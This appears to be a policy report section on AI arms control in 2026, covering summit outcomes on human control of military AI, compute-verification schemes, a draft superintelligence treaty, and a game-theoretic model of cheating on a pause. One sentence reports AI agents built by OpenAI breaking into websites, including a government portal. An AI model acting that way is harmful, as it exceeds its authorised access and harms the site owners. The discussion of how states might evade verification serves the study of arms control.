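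The understanding is wider than the 2024 pledge because it covers conventional as well as nuclear operations, but it is also weaker. In Lima, both leaders affirmed human control, while Bessent spoke of human involvement in decisions that AI "makes", which could mean only that a person approves a recommendation. The announcement was also Bessent's own account, given on television. The Chinese version, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) takes from the state news agency Xinhua, is more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", and the quoted words do not mention military operations.

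Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### Shenzhen without AI

The meeting between Trump, Xi and Putin later the same day was the first of its kind, and reports beforehand suggested that AI would be its main subject. On 11 November, the South China Morning Post reported that officials had spent weeks on a possible commitment to human control over nuclear use. Diário de Notícias' *China, EUA e Rússia negoceiam acordo sobre uso de IA* gives a detailed summary. According to Glavnoe, a Ukrainian news site, one source thought the commitment would be easy to reach because it largely matched what the governments had already said. The next table compares the subjects in the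 two summaries with the text the leaders adopted.

| Possible subject before the summit | In the declaration |
|---|---|
| Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Absent |
| A statement against nuclear war | Included |
| American proposal to discuss control of all three arsenals | Absent |
| Chinese proposal to discuss nuclear transparency | Absent |
| Advance notice of missile launches | Absent |
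| A ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems | Absent |

Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four points and does not mention AI. Three concern United Nations reform, supplies of refined fuel, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks between their countries on lowering nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no date for the talks and did not say who would take part.

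The governments do not appear to have explained why AI was left out. Russia is the most likely reason. It had not publicly endorsed the American and Chinese position on human control, and in May it had objected to similar language at the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* attributes Russian caution to a wish to keep freedom of action. That caution would also explain both of the day's results, since Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI when Putin was not in the room. But the earlier reports relied on unnamed sources, and only the consultations were confirmed, so there may never have been an agreed draft to remove.

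The format allowed little bargaining. Vedomosti, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that China wanted each leader to read a prepared statement, while the Americans wanted a freer discussion.

Ronald Reagan used the sentence on nuclear war in 1984, and he and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted it jointly the following year (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). The three powers had since endorsed it together with Britain and France. In 1985 negotiations were already under way in Geneva, and they led to a treaty two years later, but there were no such negotiations in 2026.

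Trump seemed to recognise that an agreement was far away. "It's not an easy thing to do – give them up," he said of nuclear weapons at the start of the meeting, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Afterwards he said that once a country has them, "it's very hard to not have them." Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. A few days later, Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) repeated the argument that three-way negotiations would not yet be fair or realistic. China has therefore agreed to discuss risks but still refuses to negotiate the number of weapons.

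ECFR suggests that the United States, Russia and China start with a three-way agreement on advance notice of missile launches, since Russia already has two-way agreements with the other two. It reports that China notified other countries of its missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, but Glavnoe writes that governments criticised China for failing to give the standard notice of its submarine launch in July. These accounts could both be right if the notice was late or incomplete, and a written rule would settle what counts as adequate notice.

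### Whether fear of AI brought the leaders together

Before the Beijing summit, pressure to talk grew after the American company Anthropic released its Mythos model to a limited group that excluded China, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. Officials worried that criminals could use Mythos to break into Chinese software and banks. China proposed a formal AI dialogue around the same time. Fudan University, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the two sides had narrowed their AI agenda to three risks, the first being unexpected failures. Later in the year, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into websites, including an Australian government portal.

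These are shared hazards, and the incident channel is a sensible response to them. The timing also fits, because the channel did not exist in 2024 and followed the new models. But fear of the rival was present too. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators claimed Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead, and Trump said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins". No private records are available yet to show which fear weighed more.

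Trade explains more of the Washington summit as a whole. Its economic results came with amounts and dates, which the security results mostly lacked.

| Subject | What the two governments agreed | Amount or date |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Better terms for goods of low sensitivity | $30 billion in each direction |
| Trade truce | Extension | Two months beyond 10 November |
| Coal | Chinese imports from the United States | At least 10 million tonnes a year in 2027 and 2028 |
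| Military crises | To sign a memorandum on communication | No date reported |
| AI dialogue | To exchange views | By November |
| AI incidents | To set up a channel | No date |

The leaders kept meeting because of trade, and their meetings gave officials regular chances to add something on AI, though trade does not explain why AI was on the list.

The dispute over Taiwan shows how easily politics can take priority over a common danger. China ended the nuclear risk talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, although the risk of nuclear war had not changed. In May 2026, Trump said he was holding back an arms package for Taiwan worth $12 billion or more, calling it "a very good negotiating chip". China wanted the package stopped, so Trump could have traded it for a concession on nuclear weapons, but no public concession followed.

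Ukraine and domestic politics explain much of the Shenzhen meeting. According to pre-summit reports, officials had largely dropped the war from the three-way agenda. Putin benefited from appearing beside the other two leaders despite Western sanctions. ECFR thinks Europeans have good reason to fear that the United States will trade Ukrainian interests for arms control with Russia. Trump's party had just lost control of Congress, and analysts told Reuters that he was trying to restore his standing. He had also been pressing China since September to produce more fuel, while high energy prices worried American voters. This pressure over fuel explains the declaration's fuel clause better than nuclear risk does.

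Fear of AI probably helped to produce the dialogue and the incident channel. It does not explain the three-way declaration well, because the leaders removed or never included the one subject that would have reflected that fear. The fear did not lead any government to give up something it wanted in either case.

### Weapons design at the summits

No leader is known to have raised AI-assisted weapons research at any of these meetings. The 2024 pledge concerned the decision to fire, and Bessent's account of Shenzhen concerned military operations. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* summarises Xi's remarks to Trump and Putin as covering the prevention of nuclear war, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and crisis communication. In Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026), the French news agency AFP named AI help with bioweapons among the risks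 that concern both countries, but this was the agency's own description. Trump's speech in the same report referred only to "some bad elements" in AI and rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

Two American proposals come closer. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected could include tests of whether a commercial model helps users make a weapon, but it would not naturally extend to the classified systems that governments use to design their own weapons. Yeaw's proposals on nuclear testing could affect governments' designs more directly, because physicists still need test explosions to trust a warhead design far outside their experience.

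The leaders may have said more in private. If Chinese officials had wanted to object publicly, they could have cited Aires Tide, which the NNSA had announced in June, three months before Xi came to Washington.

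## Proposals to limit the computing behind the research

Inspectors might be able to count the computers used to design weapons, even though they cannot observe the design work itself. Several researchers have proposed limits on the machines that train and run AI. Most of them want to slow the most advanced AI in general, so their rules would affect weapons design only where a laboratory's computers or models were covered.

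### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 relied on controlling uranium, which every bomb programme needed. Several of the 43 works that Hatz reviewed give computer chips the same role. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of these chips. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

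Baker and colleagues considered counting electricity or algorithms instead, but electricity has too many other uses, and an algorithm takes up too little space to find. A large data centre is much easier to spot. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate one with about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip they use as a unit of measurement, but that fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

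A limit on chips is harder to maintain than a limit on uranium. The same chips can run a chatbot, forecast the weather or simulate a warhead, and counting the chips does not reveal their use. Trained models are also easy to copy. Training one may take thousands of chips running for months, but anyone with a copy can run it on far fewer.

A fixed limit on computing would also become less effective as algorithms improve. The IAEA can keep its threshold of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 unchanged, but better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI about threefold each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, developers would need only a hundredth as much after a little over four years. The transformer architecture behind today's language models alone saved about as much computing as two years of typical algorithmic progress.

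### Checking a data centre, step by step

Suppose that a country says its 10,000-chip data centre spent the past month training a model to forecast the weather. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors would check this in five steps:

1. The owner declares its chips and what it used them for, including the model, data and code. Encryption or a secured computer keeps the details from the inspectors.
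2. Inspectors rerun random parts of the declared work on a separate group of chips and compare the results. They supply and guard these chips, while the owner controls what information leaves the room.
3. They test whether the declared model and data follow the agreed rules.
4. They check that the declared work accounts for all the computing the data centre did, for example by measuring its power use.
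5. They look for hidden data centres by tracking random samples of chips from the factory to destruction.

Step 4 resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material:

unaccounted computing = total computing done − computing the declared work required.

At a large data centre with 10,000 chips, a 5% measurement error could hide the work of 500 of them. If those 500 were H100s running at half their rated speed, they would perform about 6.4 × 10²³ operations in 30 days. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit these chips would reach in under seven weeks.

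A government that wanted to cheat would look for the step where it was least likely to be caught. If inspectors had a 30% chance of catching it at that step and a 90% chance at every other step, the overall chance of catching it would be about 30%. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could cover every step. The table shows how ready each layer was in mid-2025.

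| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Some chips had the basic features, probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Added devices sample the data passing between chips | Needed design and testing |
| Analog sensors | Meters compare power use with the declared work | Needed design and testing |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Could start with little preparation |
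| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Governments use their own spies and sensors | Already in use for other agreements |

The UK AI Security Institute had already used on-chip security features to test a model confidentially in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic was cooperating, but a government trying to cheat would attack the chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. If existing chips proved insecure, replacing four million of them would cost about $120 billion. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on these mechanisms and expected reliable ones to take another two to five years.

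The three layers that could start soonest depend on people, and work best when many employees know about a violation and some of them object to it.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. In November 2025 they published a complete draft treaty to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would limit the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in a training run.

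| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, to modify a model older than the agreement | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, unless banned above | Approved methods only, with written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |

The ceiling is below current training levels. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, released in 2024. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low to leave room for better algorithms, and they would also restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Without these restrictions, the threefold annual gain would soon make the ceiling too high. Few arms-control proposals have gone as far in limiting research itself.

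Under one proposal, any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be kept at a declared site. Such a group cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Governments would have 120 days to register these groups and move them where necessary. Under favourable assumptions, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, power measurements and reruns of past work. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

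The draft also allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspicious sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection unanimously. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence. If a country appeared to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then escalate to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

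Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### How long restraint stays verifiable

A treaty that worked at first might become harder to verify. Gan models two countries that pause AI development while their stock of chips keeps growing. The follower starts six months behind the leader. Computing power doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only once a year because extra chips bring diminishing returns. The follower also learns from the leader's discoveries, which initially provide 81% of its progress.

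A follower that secretly broke the pause on the first day would need 12 months to catch up. If it waited a year before cheating, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The gap in ability would be the same each time, but the follower would have more chips the longer it waited.

Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond, and 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

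2.5 ≥ 3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p,

where p is the chance that the other side finds out in time to respond. This requires p to be at least 32%. If monitoring produces m findings a month on average, and the other side has w months to act, then p = 1 − e^(−mw), so m must be at least 0.383/w. A shorter window requires more monitoring.

Monitoring that produces m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m points. A joint pause is worth 1.5 points more than a race, so neither country will accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. Together, these two limits mean that the agreement needs a window of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. The next table shows how that date changes under other assumptions in a planned 36-month pause.

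| Assumption | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| A country needs two months to respond after a finding | 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader | Never supportable |

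Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so these months are not forecasts. The general result, that growing computing power leaves less time to respond, is more reliable, but it also depends partly on policy. The draft agreement would let the executive council cap annual chip production, which would slow the loss of response time.

Two features of the model make agreement look easier than it might be. A 32% chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Governments that feared extinction would want a much higher chance of detection, and therefore more monitoring. Gan also counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the military secrets it might reveal, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

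### Leaving the agreement

Governments will also want to know how an agreement to limit computing would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds that none sets out the conditions under which the treaty would no longer be needed. Most describe only how a dissatisfied member may leave.

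Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely resume. A fixed period is easy to verify, but companies that expected the limits to lapse could use the time to prepare to rush ahead afterwards. Asking experts to decide when AI is safe might tie the limits more closely to the danger, but governments might not accept their decision.

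A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading data centre took. The main worry is that a country outside the agreement might start building one, and members would need to respond before that country caught up. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice. A departing country would also have to hand over or disable its larger groups of chips, and could still face military action if it then tried to build superintelligence.

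By Gan's numbers, the follower could catch up secretly in less than six months once the pause had lasted two years, so a government that wanted to leave might do better to cheat than to give a year's notice. Shorter notice would make honest withdrawal more attractive but give everyone else less time to prepare.

### A weapons laboratory with a licensed model

Los Alamos, with its OpenAI model on a classified supercomputer, provides a hard test for these proposals.

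The draft agreement would cover the machine, since it defines a chip group to include "every supercomputer". But the agreement would not stop the laboratory from using the model to design a warhead. Its limits apply to training, and OpenAI finished training this model before the laboratory received it. The draft also permits research on specific applications that does not make AI more capable in general. Warhead design seems to qualify, since Scher and colleagues wrote the rules to prevent superintelligence.

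The rules would apply if the laboratory trained the model further on its own weapons data. A supercomputer with 2,000 H100s, running at half speed, could exceed 10²² FLOP in less than three hours. Above that level, the laboratory would need a Chinese inspector's written consent and would have to give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to its training data. An American government would almost certainly refuse those terms. The draft allows sensitive sites to have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors, but the checks would still be meant to detect forbidden training rather than warheads.

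Baker and colleagues mention a possible rule against specialised military models, perhaps enforced by limiting the use of weapons data in training. They add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Their scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and a fast model that imitates one weapons simulation might need much less computing power.

The closest these proposals come to controlling a copy of a model licensed to a laboratory is to encrypt the model so that only approved chips could run it, and to record every use. The laboratory would then have to install hardware trusted by a rival in a classified system. Even if it agreed, its scientists could still use ordinary simulation codes or a model of their own.

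Governments could instead ban warhead simulations outright. A secured computer could in principle examine a laboratory's code and report only "pass" or "fail", much as New START's covers let inspectors count warheads without seeing their design. But someone would first have to write a test to recognise warhead simulations, and that test might reveal weapons secrets. The laboratory could also leave the forbidden code out of its declaration, so inspectors would still need to account for everything the laboratory's computers did.

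No nuclear power has accepted inspection of this kind. Even the inspectors at missile factories under the 1987 treaty stayed outside the design offices. A government might allow a meter on the laboratory's power supply to show how busy the computer was, but it would almost certainly refuse to let a rival examine the code.

### The case against AI arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach. They expect American courts and agencies to enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party ignores it. In their view, China wants international controls because it is behind in AI and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They also call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count, because the same model can write a legal brief and help design proteins without any change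 that an inspector could see.

Dodge and Hochberg draw the same lesson from history, noting that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing, and that the Soviet Union often broke its agreements. They want the United States to deny its adversaries chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing, and to develop AI as quickly as possible.

The argument that a treaty limiting computing could not be verified is strong for weapons design, as Los Alamos shows, but weaker for large training runs, which require thousands of chips. Its supporters favour export controls, which also depend on knowing where those chips go. As evidence that no treaty could be enforced, they cite a Singapore fraud case over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. These leaks weaken export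 controls too. Under a treaty, China would at least have a reason to help find missing chips, if it wanted to keep using its own.

The historical record is also more mixed than they suggest. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, but it destroyed the missiles covered by the closely inspected treaty of 1987. That treaty removed a class of weapons for many years, but inspection did not guarantee lasting compliance. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it.

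Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory and wrote shortly before Dodge and Hochberg, take a more favourable view of that record. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), they argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks, but they agree that its methods are not ready for AI. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty could distinguish two similar missiles by measuring neutrons, but nobody has an equally objective test for whether an AI system will cause harm. They conclude that AI researchers should help develop such tests. This is a better response to poor verification than giving up, although it offers governments little they could use now.

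Gan's model partly supports the suspicion of China. If the leader could expect 55% of the control in an open race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from a pause and have more reason to cheat. The last supportable month would fall from 18.9 to 10.8. But Dodge and Hochberg do not show that China wants a limit on computing. The 2025 Chinese plan they cite calls for international cooperation, shared technology and a new world AI organisation.

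No government appears to have endorsed a cap on the computing used for AI, or any limit on the computers in its own weapons laboratories. American export controls restrict the chips that China can buy, but they do not limit what American laboratories can run.
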